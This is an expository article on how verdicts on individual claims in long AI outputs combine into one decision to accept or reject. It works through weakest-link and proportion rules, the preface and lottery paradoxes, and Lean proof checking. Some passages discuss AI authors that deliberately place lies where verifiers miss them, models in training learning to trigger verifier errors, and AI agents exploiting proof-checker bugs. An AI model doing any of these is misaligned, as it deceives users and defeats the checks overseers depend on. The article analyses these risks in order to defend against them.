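# How verdicts on individual claims should combine into a decision to trust a whole AI output

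## Claims, verdicts and the decision to accept an output

Claim-level verification is a way of checking long AI-written texts. A program splits the text into short statements, and a second program or a person judges each one against evidence. Researchers developed the method to check facts in chatbot answers and now use versions of it on research reports, mathematical reasoning and the work of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser. The method yields a separate judgement on each statement, but an editor deciding whether to publish a report, or a doctor deciding whether to act on one, needs a single yes or no for the whole report.

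### Splitting and judging

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, break the usual procedure into four steps: extract the claims, retrieve evidence for each, verify each claim against its evidence, and compute an overall score. A claim here is one statement or reasoning step that is true or false by itself. The verifier is the model, program or person that judges the claim, and its verdict is a pass, a flag, or a score between 0 and 1.

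Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set three requirements for extracting claims. The original text must entail each claim, the claims together must cover everything checkable in the text, and each claim must keep its meaning when it stands alone. The last requirement is easy to get wrong. In their example, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles yields the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier that searches for this may find Smith opposing the regulation of AI and flag the claim, even though the original sentence was correct. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), citing earlier work on decomposition, notes that splitting text too finely can remove context and add noise.

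An output has no natural number of claims either. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, but it could be split further to include "California exists". Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE, a fact-checking pipeline from the same year, split a description of one museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place". Wan and colleagues examined the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer and found fault with 39. The result of any rule that counts claims therefore depends on how the text is split, and trivial truths raise the share of passes as much as substantive ones do.

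When Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against web search results, the annotators found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%; the rest were inconclusive. Contradicted and inconclusive claims are usually merged into one "unsupported" class, so a flag typically means that evidence is missing, not that the claim was proven false. Some systems let the verifier answer "unsure" instead, but *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) warns that it may then answer "unsure" to everything, leaving nothing to score. Treating "supported" as "true" and "unsupported" as "false" is a simplification that makes the arithmetic possible.

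### From many verdicts to one decision

Checkers assess the reliability of individual claims, but readers use the whole text. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, illustrate this gap with a text of 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer who has time to check 5. Even a reviewer who never errs has a (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or 76%, chance of drawing five true claims. Someone who initially gave the text a 50% chance of being reliable should raise that to only 57% after all five claims pass.

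Checking all 40 claims removes sampling error, but the verifier still gets some verdicts wrong. To use the 40 verdicts together, the user needs a combination rule, which is a function that turns all the verdicts on an output into one score or decision. Mistakes in individual verdicts and mistakes about the whole output have separate names.

| | Good, but turned away | Bad, but let through |
|---|---|---|
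| One claim | False alarm: the verifier flags a true claim | Miss: the verifier passes a false claim |
| Whole output | False rejection: the rule rejects a sound output | Missed deception: the rule accepts a deceptive output |

People disagree about whether a false alarm or a miss is the worse error on a claim. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) say a false alarm leads to a retry or a hedge shown to the user, while a miss ships a hallucination "with an approval stamp on it". In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026), whose company sells a fact-checker, emphasize that false alarms in review work take up an expert's time and teach people to ignore the checker. How either error affects the whole output depends on the rule for combining verdicts, since one false alarm makes a strict rule reject a sound report that a lenient rule would still accept.

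Factory inspectors have dealt with the errors in the lower row of the table for decades. They judge a shipment from its individual parts, and may reject a good one (the producer's risk) or accept a bad one (the consumer's risk). But nobody chooses which parts of a shipment are defective, whereas the author of a deceptive report chooses which claims are false.

### Honest error and deception

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible origins for one false sentence, that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The paper calls all three deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025)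 defines deception more narrowly, as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and "missed deception" is closer to this definition. Whether a model can consider anything false is a hard question. The choice of a combination rule depends on a simpler one, whether something selected the false claims for their effect or they occurred more or less at random.

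A claim is load-bearing if its falsity would overturn the output's conclusion or the action based on it. Suppose 4 of a report's 40 claims are load-bearing and the author makes honest mistakes in two claims at random. There is an 81% chance that neither mistake affects a load-bearing claim. A deceptive author needs only one false claim and will make it one of the four. Honest errors are not perfectly random, since they cluster where the model's knowledge is limited. Sycophancy falls between honest error and deception because it leans toward the conclusion the user hoped for.

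The deceptive author may also choose the kind of falsehood that the verifier tends to miss. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers in model training, separates random verifier errors from systematic ones. Systematic errors depend on features of the text, such as its format or a keyword, and a model in training can learn to trigger them, which it can't do with random errors. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes therefore probably overstates how often the verifier would catch falsehoods chosen to get past it. A misleading report may also contain no false claims, and then the catch rate is irrelevant.

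### What the user wants to accept

Accepting an output can mean judging at least three things: that everything in it is true, that its conclusion is true, or that the output is safe to act on. For example, a clinic might ask an AI system whether to move its patients from one blood-pressure drug to a cheaper one, and receive a report concluding that the cheaper drug works equally well.

If the report gets the year of one trial wrong and everything else right, "everything here is true" is false, but the conclusion is still true and the clinic can safely switch. Suppose instead that the year is right, but the report leaves out that the cheaper drug is dangerous in combination with a medicine many of these patients take. Every claim and the conclusion would then be true, but switching could kill someone.

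The conclusion can also be right for bad reasons, for example when the trials in the report concern a different drug. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a verifier's error if the designer wants valid reasoning, and a success if only the answer matters. For the reasoning to be valid, the listed claims must together establish the conclusion. Splitters rarely extract the statement that they do, called the side-claim, but safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, often include it explicitly.

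Whether it is safe to act on an output depends on the stakes as well as the text. Bańka and Chudziak give a rule for this. Let *V* be the gain from accepting a reliable output, *L* the loss from accepting an unreliable one, and *p* the probability, given the check, that the output is reliable. Accepting is worthwhile when *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ 0, that is, when *p* ≥ *L*/(*V* + *L*). If the loss from a wrong switch is nine times the gain from a right one, the clinic needs 90% confidence; if the loss is ninety-nine times the gain, it needs 99%. Two users with the same report and verdicts can therefore reasonably decide differently if their stakes differ.

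### Two combination problems

Combining verdicts can mean combining different verifiers' verdicts on one claim, or verdicts on many different claims. Methods that suit one task can make no sense for the other.

When four verifiers judge the same claim and only one flags it, at least one verifier is wrong, and the vote count is evidence about which. When one verifier judges 40 different claims and flags one, all 40 verdicts may be correct, because 39 of the claims can be true and one false. The 39 passes therefore do not outvote the flag if, for example, the flagged claim gives a wrong dose.

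GauntletScore, the fact-checker that Hobbs and Hinson describe, handles both problems, but differently. It sends each part of a claim to two or three models from different providers and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree on it. The whole claim then holds only if all its parts hold.

Extra verifiers add less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges carry about two effective votes. The decision can also depend on whether the user combines votes on each claim or on the whole report. Suppose five verifiers read a report with three claims, and a different verifier flags each claim as false. Each claim passes by four votes to one, so a user who takes the majority on each claim accepts the report. But three of the five verifiers have judged a claim false, so a user who asks each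 verifier about the whole report and takes the majority rejects it.

### The running example

To compare rules, suppose a verifier checks a report of 40 claims. It flags 5% of true claims and 80% of false ones, and its errors are independent, so a mistake on one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. If all 40 claims are true, the verifier raises two flags on average. If one claim is false, the average rises only to 2.75, which makes it hard to choose a rule.

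The forty claims in the example are a modest number. The answers that Wan and colleagues annotated averaged 465 words and, by their counts, about 18 claims, so forty claims correspond to roughly a thousand words. A research report by an AI agent can contain hundreds of claims.

The example needs two error rates because a single accuracy figure can hide the one that matters, which is how often unsupported claims pass. Do Rosario and Atef compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a much cheaper model on 495 claims. The two scored within a point of each other on the usual measure, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims, but Astra passed 14.1% of the unsupported claims and the cheaper model passed 23.2%.

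Two studies bear on whether the assumed rates are realistic. Hobbs and Hinson ran their system on 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, each claim paired with a document to check it against. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *DeepFact*, where the verifier must check claims from research reports against the wider literature. Their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents rather than search snippets. They do not state its catch rate, but their other figures imply that it is about 80%.

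| Verifier and test | True claims flagged | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5% | 80% |
| GauntletScore, average of eleven datasets (Hobbs and Hinson) | 18.1% | 77.2% |
| One of its models alone, same claims | 10.9% | 66.6% |
| GauntletScore, reasoning-step dataset only | 4.0% | 85.3% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 (Huang and colleagues) | 8.1% | about 80% |

A catch rate of 80% is therefore achievable, but a false-alarm rate of 5% is somewhat optimistic. Good performance is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval, using the older GPT-4.1, cost $1.16 a claim, or about $46 for a 40-claim report. Less thorough checking of long answers does much worse. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EAVer* that Claude Opus 4.8 without web search passed 69% of unsupported claims on one benchmark and 42% on another. Their own verifiers, small models trained to search, passed between 36%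 and 59%. Human checking isn't a safe fallback either, since PhD-level specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues, working unaided in their own fields, were right on 60.8% of test claims with known answers.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because one bad source page can make several verdicts wrong at once. Bańka and Chudziak list correlated errors among the features of real texts that their model leaves out.

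These are the candidate rules for turning the 40 verdicts into one decision:

- Weakest-link rule: accept only if every claim passes or, where verdicts are scores, judge the output by its lowest score.
- Proportion score: accept if the share of claims that pass reaches a set level, as with FActScore, a 2023 factuality measure, and its successors.
- Majority: accept if more than half of the votes are passes, whether the votes come from verifiers or from claims.
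- Weighted score: give some claims, such as the load-bearing ones, more influence on the total than others.
- Calibrated threshold: use past outputs of known quality to set a cut-off that keeps a chosen error rate below a limit.
- Steps or result: for a trajectory, the full sequence of steps including the final answer, score each step (as process reward models do) or score only the result.

The limit can equally well be a count instead of a share. In the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, this count is the acceptance number, the most defective items an inspector may find in a sample and still accept the lot. For a report, it would be the most flags the user tolerates, and the strictest choice is zero.

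## Accepting an output only if every claim passes

The weakest-link rule sets the number of tolerated flags at zero. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The author of a report asserts all its claims together, as one long "and" statement, which logicians call a conjunction.
2. A conjunction is false if any of its parts is false.
3. A flagged claim is false.
4. A user should reject a report whose conjunction is false.

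If all four are true, a single flag is enough to reject the report.

### Testing the premises

Nobody disputes the logic of conjunction, but each of the other premises fails for some reports.

Some philosophers hold that someone who publishes a text of hundreds of sentences asserts only that the vast majority are true, not that all of them are. This view suits an encyclopedia, whose readers look up one fact at a time, but not a mathematical argument, where later lines depend on earlier ones and one bad line can ruin the result. A research report mixes a few claims that the recommendation depends on with many that an editor could delete without changing it.

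A flag is also weaker evidence of falsehood than the argument needs, since it usually means only that the verifier found no support for the claim. Even if a user treats "unsupported" as "false", some flags will be false alarms. In the running example, a report with one false claim among 40 receives on average 1.95 flags on true claims and 0.8 on the false one, so about seven in ten flags are mistaken.

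Rejecting every report that contains a falsehood means rejecting some whose only errors are trivial. The clinic, for instance, could safely act on its report even though it gives the wrong year for one trial. The philosopher Cevolani proposes a notion of "fallible belief", under which an author can rationally believe the contents of a book while expecting it to contain errors. The proposal builds on theories of how close a false statement can come to the truth. But a report that is close to the truth can still be unsafe, since its one error may be the dose.

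A defender of the strict rule can answer that a small error is evidence about the rest of the report, because an AI system that invented a year may have invented a trial result in the same way. That is a good reason to check the rest more closely, but a weak reason to discard it unchecked.

The user could instead apply the rule only to the claims that the report's conclusion depends on. If there are four of these, the verifier passes all four 81% of the time when they are true, and 17% of the time when exactly one is false. The clinic would no longer reject a sound report because a date failed the check. But someone now has to identify correctly which claims the conclusion depends on, and a deceptive author has a strong incentive to present the decisive falsehood as a background detail.

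### Three ways to score a conjunction

Some verifiers return scores instead of passes and flags. Suppose a verifier gives *n* claims the scores *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, where each score is the probability that the claim is true. The user wants the probability that all *n* are true, which depends on how the claims are related as well as on their individual scores.

The probability that claims A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. If the claims are independent, learning that A is true doesn't change the probability of B, so the result is the product of their individual probabilities, *p*₁ × *p*₂. For *n* independent claims, it is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* gives the example of twelve independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, which have only about a 28% chance of all being true.

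The minimum of the claims' probabilities is an upper bound on the probability that they are all true, because they can't all be true unless the least probable one is. The two probabilities are equal when the truth of the least probable claim guarantees the truth of the others. For example, if an AI system copies 40 figures from one table, and the table is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the probability that all 40 are right equals the probability that any one of them is.

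**One minus the summed doubts.** Call 1 − *p* the doubt about a claim. The probability that at least one of two claims is false is the sum of their doubts, minus the probability that both are false, which the sum counts twice. It is therefore at most the sum. The same holds as further claims join, so

P(all true) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

This lower bound holds however the claims depend on one another. The probability that every claim is true equals the bound when no two claims can be false together. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the bound falls below zero and is useless.

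| Claims and score of each | Summed-doubt lower bound | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 claims at 99.75% | 90% | 90.5% | 99.75% |
| 40 claims at 99% | 60% | 67% | 99% |
| 12 claims at 90% | 0% | 28% | 90% |
| 40 claims at 90% | 0% | 1.5% | 90% |

Multiplying the claims' probabilities gives the probability that all of them are true if the claims rest on unrelated evidence. Claims in a report often share sources, so they tend to be true or false together, and the probability that all are true then usually lies between the product and the lowest individual probability. It can fall below the product when one claim being true makes another less likely, as when a report makes several predictions and at least one must be wrong.

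For the clinic that needs 90% confidence, the product and the lower bound set almost the same standard. If its 40 claims are equally doubtful, the lower bound allows 0.25% doubt in each, and the product allows 0.26%. A user with high standards can therefore use the lower bound, which is guaranteed without assuming independence, and require only slightly more confidence in each claim.

The minimum claim score is useful mainly for rejecting a report. If one claim that the conclusion needs scores 70%, the probability that all 40 claims are true can't exceed 70%. If the clinic requires more than that, it can reject the report without checking the other 39. As an estimate for the whole report, the minimum is far too high when the report is long, because forty claims at 90% each get the same score as a single claim at 90%. Designers of process reward models nevertheless use both the minimum and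 the product to score steps of reasoning, and writers of safety cases face a similar choice when they combine confidence in sub-claims.

### What the rule does to 40 claims

In the running example, the verifier's false-alarm rate is 5%. A report of 40 true claims passes only if the verifier raises no false alarms, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%. The rule rejects about 87% of such reports.

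If one claim is a lie, the report passes only if the verifier misses the lie and raises no false alarm on the other 39 claims. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.95³⁹, or 2.7%. The rule therefore rejects 97.3% of such reports, although the verifier catches only 80% of lies. The difference arises because in 17.3% of these reports, the verifier misses the lie but flags a true claim. The lie is the only flagged claim in 11% of them.

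Most of the 97.3% rejection rate doesn't depend on the verifier's ability to recognise falsehood. If the verifier flagged 5% of all claims at random, true or false, the rule would still reject 87% of the reports that contain a lie. The real verifier's ability to tell false claims from true ones adds only ten percentage points.

Rejection therefore carries almost no information. If the user starts out thinking it equally likely that the report is wholly true or contains exactly one lie, a rejection lowers the probability that it is wholly true from 50% to 47%. Acceptance raises it much more, to 83%, but the clinic needs 90%. Acceptance under even this strictest possible rule would justify switching drugs only if the clinic had started with at least about 66% confidence in the report.

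The problem grows with length.

| Claims in the report | Wholly true report rejected | Report with one lie accepted | False-alarm rate per claim needed to keep false rejection at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 13% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64% | 7.5% | 0.26% |
| 40 | 87% | 2.7% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.12% | 0.05% |

The rule rejects more than half of wholly true reports that contain 14 or more claims. An author can improve a report's chance of passing by writing less, or by packing several facts into one sentence that the splitter treats as a single claim. Training creates the same incentive when developers reward a model only if every claim passes.

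To keep false rejection at 5% for 40 claims, the verifier's false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.13%, roughly a fortieth of the assumed rate. If it did, and the verifier still caught 80% of lies, the rule would accept 19% of the reports with one lie, up from 2.7%. Acceptance rises because false alarms on true claims had been causing the rule to reject most of the reports whose lie the verifier missed. With few false alarms, rejection depends almost entirely on the verifier catching the lie.

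The verifiers with measured error rates have false-alarm rates far above 0.13%. At DeepFact-Eval's rate of 8.1%, a wholly true report of 40 claims would pass 3.4% of the time. At GauntletScore's average of 18.1%, about one such report in 3,000 would pass.

These figures again assume independence, here between the verifier's errors. If its false alarms always occurred together, perhaps because one misleading web page spoiled every verdict, the rule would reject only 5% of wholly true reports. If no two ever occurred together, the rule would reject every wholly true report of 20 claims. The summed-doubt bound holds however the errors are related, so a false-alarm rate of 0.125% per claim (5% divided by 40) keeps false rejection at or below 5%. Statisticians use the same division, the Bonferroni correction, when they run many tests at once.

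A user who sees most good reports fail will be tempted to run the check again. If the verifier's errors were independent between runs, a wholly true report would pass at least one of ten runs 75% of the time, and a report with one lie would do so 24% of the time. Accepting a report that passes any of ten runs therefore makes a strict rule lenient. It is better to have someone look at each flagged claim, and a wholly true report of this length would have about two.

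### Believing every claim but not the report

A report can pass every check and still probably contain a false claim. Suppose one claim in twenty is false before checking. A claim that passes is then 98.9% likely to be true. If all 40 claims in a report pass, the probability that all are true is 64%, and for 100 claims it is 33%. The user of the longer report can therefore be confident in each claim and still think it likely that at least one is false.

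Philosophers call this the preface paradox. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagined an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that the new book contains at least one, and says so in the preface. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. The paradox does not depend on numerical probabilities, because the author's past mistakes are reason enough to expect another.

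The philosopher Henry Kyburg had reached a similar result in 1961 with a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* (2006) sets it out for 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins, and a rule that permits belief in anything at least 99% probable:

1. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so the rule permits the belief, for each ticket, that it will lose.
2. If rational belief in several statements always extends to their conjunction, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose.
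3. One ticket is certain to win, so it is also rational to believe that not every ticket will lose.
4. Joining these two beliefs produces belief in a contradiction.

The summed-doubt bound is also exact for the lottery, because no two tickets can both win. The hundred doubts of 1% add up to 100%, so the probability that every ticket loses is zero. Taking the minimum would give "every ticket loses" a score of 99%.

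Some part of the derivation must be rejected. Kyburg rejected the principle in the second step, closure under conjunction. Silva explains that many agree because the risk of a false conjunction grows with each uncertain part, and closure could oblige people to believe a statement they can see is probably false. Makinson drew a related distinction between the rationality of each belief in a set and the rationality of the set as a whole. On this account, the author's separate beliefs are rational but the collection is not, and Makinson thought the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence was that the author would have to change some of those beliefs.

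For a long report, giving up closure means the user may rely on any claim that passed without accepting the whole report as true. This suits someone looking up a single figure. The clinic needs several claims to be true at once, but not all 40. If its decision rests on four that passed, the probability that all four are true is about 96%, which meets its 90% requirement even though the whole report's 64% does not. This reasoning assumes that those four claims establish the conclusion.

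Kyburg's critics ask how anyone could learn from a paradox if inconsistent beliefs are acceptable, since a paradox is a set of plausible statements that cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply for Kyburg, that inconsistency is tolerable in a large set but becomes intolerable as the set shrinks. A careful reader treats a report in the same way. An undiscovered mistake somewhere among 40 claims is normal, but when two claims contradict each other, the reader needs a correction before relying on either.

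The other option is to give up the fixed threshold for belief. A user could raise the threshold for each claim as the report gets longer, as the 0.25% allowance does for 40 claims. The drawback is that the same claim, with the same evidence, may be acceptable in a short memo but not in a long report. Silva also describes a version in which belief requires complete certainty. A user who demanded certainty would never accept a report that an ordinary verifier had checked. Silva also covers a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb that aims to keep closure, consistency and probability together.

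A more thorough reply is to drop acceptance as a separate state of mind and keep only probabilities. The clinic would then estimate the probability that the conclusion is true and check whether it is high enough for the stakes, without ever having to say that it believes the report.

Makinson (2012) returned to the subject in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* and partly defended conjunction as a "lossy" rule. The summed-doubt bound limits the loss. A user may join two claims if they assign the joint claim the sum of the two doubts.

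Neither giving up closure nor raising the threshold answers what Silva calls the problem of merely statistical evidence. Many philosophers hold that a probability based only on a statistic is sometimes not enough for belief, however high it is. Someone who believes a claim because 98.9% of passed claims are true has only this kind of evidence. A verifier that returns a supporting passage gives the user better evidence, and the user can check whether the passage supports the claim.

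### When the rule costs almost nothing

The weakest-link rule fails on long reports because small doubts accumulate. In deductive logic, however, confidence does not fall as derivations get longer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*. A human referee can still misread a line, and is more likely to do so in a long proof. Mathematicians avoid this by writing the proof as code for a proof checker such as Lean, which tests every step against fixed rules. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, which must accept every proof (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

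In November 2026 this method settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof working with the AI model Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that it came as a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. A day after its release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

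The proof has 17 million lines. If each line counted as one claim, a verifier would need a false-alarm rate of about three in a billion to keep the chance of wrongly rejecting the whole proof at 5%. A proof checker manages this because it only tests whether a step follows by the rules, and a correctly written step does. It doesn't search for evidence or judge plausibility. But the author must spell out steps that a human reader would fill in.

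A computer can still fail to finish the check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes how Anthropic asked him to examine 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. His machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

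Misses are rare too, but a miss would be serious because a kernel bug could let a false proof through. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers published reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. Some people feared that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so without explicit instructions.

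The developers responded by adding more checkers. Users can require all of them to accept a proof, which applies the weakest-link rule again, this time to several checkers of the same steps. With ordinary fact-checkers this would greatly increase false alarms, but proof checkers raise so few that adding another makes little difference. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The software that builds and runs con-leche could still have bugs, so de Moura recommends also using con-ron, a version written in a different programming language and unlikely to be affected by the same bugs.

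Once a checker has accepted a proof of the right statement, nobody needs to decide which steps the conclusion depends on. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that, at least in theory, only the proof's existence then matters, not its contents. An author who wanted to deceive would gain nothing by manipulating the steps and would have to tamper with the statement or the checker.

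The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore based their certificate on four conditions: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib, and several checkers accepted the proof. The conclusion depends on all four claims being true, instead of 17 million, and adding four small probabilities of error gives a useful upper bound on the chance that at least one claim is false.

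Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove that version, so the checker would expose the mistake. But the checker would accept a proof of a true statement that differs from the intended one. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that the code did. In one case the paper proved a conjecture open since 1960, while the main theorem in the code was one of the paper's corollaries.

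This check was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. The check is harder when the definitions are new. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

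## Scoring an output by its share of supported claims, with and without weights

Ordinary fact-checkers raise far more false alarms than proof checkers, so anyone who wants to accept long reports has to tolerate some flagged claims. The usual score is the share of claims that pass. Researchers developed this score to compare language models, and it suits that purpose. It is a much weaker test of a single report, because one decisive falsehood barely changes the share.

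### From a share to an F-score

FActScore, published in 2023 and first applied to machine-written biographies, is the simplest version. If an output has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, its score is the precision:

P = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

An output with 36 supported claims out of 40 scores 90%. But a model can also score 100% by making one safe statement and stopping. SAFE, the 2024 pipeline, therefore adds a measure of how much the output says. Its users choose a number *K*, the count of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, and calculate recall as

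R = min(*S*/*K*, 1).

The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so the score is high only when both are high. Here are three answers to one question, with *K* set at 30.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 10 | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Medium | 36 of 40 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
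| Long | 72 of 80 | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The short answer ranks first on precision alone but last on F1@K. The long answer has twice as many unsupported claims as the medium one but gets the same F1@K score. Wan and colleagues call this a "verbosity blindspot". It arises because recall stops rising once an answer has *K* supported claims, and F1@K does not penalise further length.

They also object to how researchers choose *K*. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested in a domain, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. If the other models made fewer claims and *K* fell from 30 to 20, the short answer's score would rise from 50% to 67% with no change to its text.

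FaStFact, the system by Wan and colleagues, replaces *K* with *K*′, the number of claims that human annotators think a splitter should extract from that particular answer. Its recall is

R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|*S* − *K*′|)),

where γ controls how steeply the score falls. Recall is 1 when *S* equals *K*′ and drops on either side, so a splitter that produces duplicates lowers the score. But *K*′ describes the answer, not what the question called for. The short answer, if correctly split, now gets full marks, which was the problem SAFE introduced recall to solve. An unsupported claim also counts twice, because it lowers precision and leaves *S* below *K*′. And a user with a new report has no human count to compare it with.

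All these scores depend on what counts as support. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a citation that backed it. They then gradually replaced the true claims with their false counterparts. A score that compared claims only with their cited sources stayed flat, even when every claim was false. A score based on independent searches fell as the share of false claims rose.

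### Ranking models and accepting one report

Song and colleagues used VeriScore to rank 16 models, averaging each model's F1@K over many prompts. Averaging reveals differences that are too small to detect in a single output. In the running example, one lie lowers the average share of claims that pass from 95% to 93.1%. In a single report, chance alone moves the share by about 3.4 points (one standard deviation), more than the 1.9-point drop. If two models write 400 reports each and one of them puts a lie in every report, chance moves each model's average by only about 0.2 points. The less truthful model is then easy to identify, although nobody could pick out its reports one at a time.

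A ranking of models also stays the same when the verifier is too lenient, provided it is equally lenient to every model, but a fixed cut-off becomes unreliable. Wan and colleagues ran several pipelines on 400 human-annotated answers. The average score was 0.792 from the annotations, 0.780 from FaStFact, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE. With a cut-off of 0.9, the average answer would pass under SAFE and fail under FaStFact.

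Even FaStFact's close agreement with the annotators comes partly from errors that cancel out. It scored biographies higher than the annotators did (0.677 against 0.522) and answers from the HelloBench benchmark lower (0.774 against 0.889). This cancellation doesn't help an editor who has to judge a single biography.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging claim scores is the best way to score a whole answer. One of their methods scored each claim by how consistently ten other answers from the same model supported it. The average claim score predicted an answer's factuality fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.74 on biographies. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But they defined an answer's factuality as the share of its claims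 that were true, which is itself an average. A doctor may instead need to know whether a report contains even one dangerous error, and Bouchard and colleagues accept that the lowest score may be better in high-risk uses.

The same study tested deleting doubtful claims instead of rejecting the whole answer. Removing the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. This may be worthwhile for a biography, but in the clinic's report it might remove the only warning about a drug interaction, which would make the report more dangerous even as its score rose.

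### Allowing four flags in forty

Suppose the clinic accepts a 40-claim report if the verifier flags at most four claims, which is the same as requiring a 90% share. A wholly true report passes unless it collects five or more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of four or fewer is

Σ C(40, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(40−*j*), for *j* from 0 to 4,

or 95.2%. False rejection therefore falls from 87% under the weakest-link rule to about 5%.

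A report with one lie can pass in two ways. The verifier may miss the lie (20%) and raise at most four false alarms on the other 39 claims (95.6%), or it may catch the lie (80%) and raise at most three false alarms (87.1%). The chance that the report passes is therefore 0.2 × 0.956 + 0.8 × 0.871, or 88.8%. In about seven out of ten such reports, the verifier flags the lie and the clinic accepts the report anyway.

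| False claims among the 40 | Accepted with at most four flags | Accepted with no flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 13% |
| 1 | 89% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 77% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 39% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 1.5% | almost never |

The share of supported claims detects general carelessness well. If a model invents a fifth of its facts, the rule stops nearly all its reports. But it does almost nothing to stop an author who needs only one lie. If a user starts at even odds between a wholly true report and one with a single lie, acceptance raises the probability that the report is wholly true only to 52%, so it is almost worthless as evidence. Rejection is more informative and lowers that probability to 30%.

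Even with a perfect verifier, the four-flag allowance would let through every report containing up to four lies. The allowance exists to absorb false alarms, so the user should shrink it as the false-alarm rate falls and drop it once false alarms are rare enough.

Another problem with stating the allowance as a percentage is that it grows with the report's length. At 10%, a report of 100 claims can have ten flagged claims and still pass, and one containing a single lie passes about 98% of the time. An author can raise the allowance by padding the report with easy true claims.

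### Error rates for claims and for documents

Because small doubts accumulate, a low error rate for claims can mean a high one for documents.

*DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) evaluates a system that reads start-ups' pitch decks for a British investment fund and writes cited reports on them. Two analysts checked all 240 cited claims in 20 reports. The sources fully supported 202 claims (84.2%), partly supported 22 and did not support 10, and the analysts could not open the sources for the other 6. Yet 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction.

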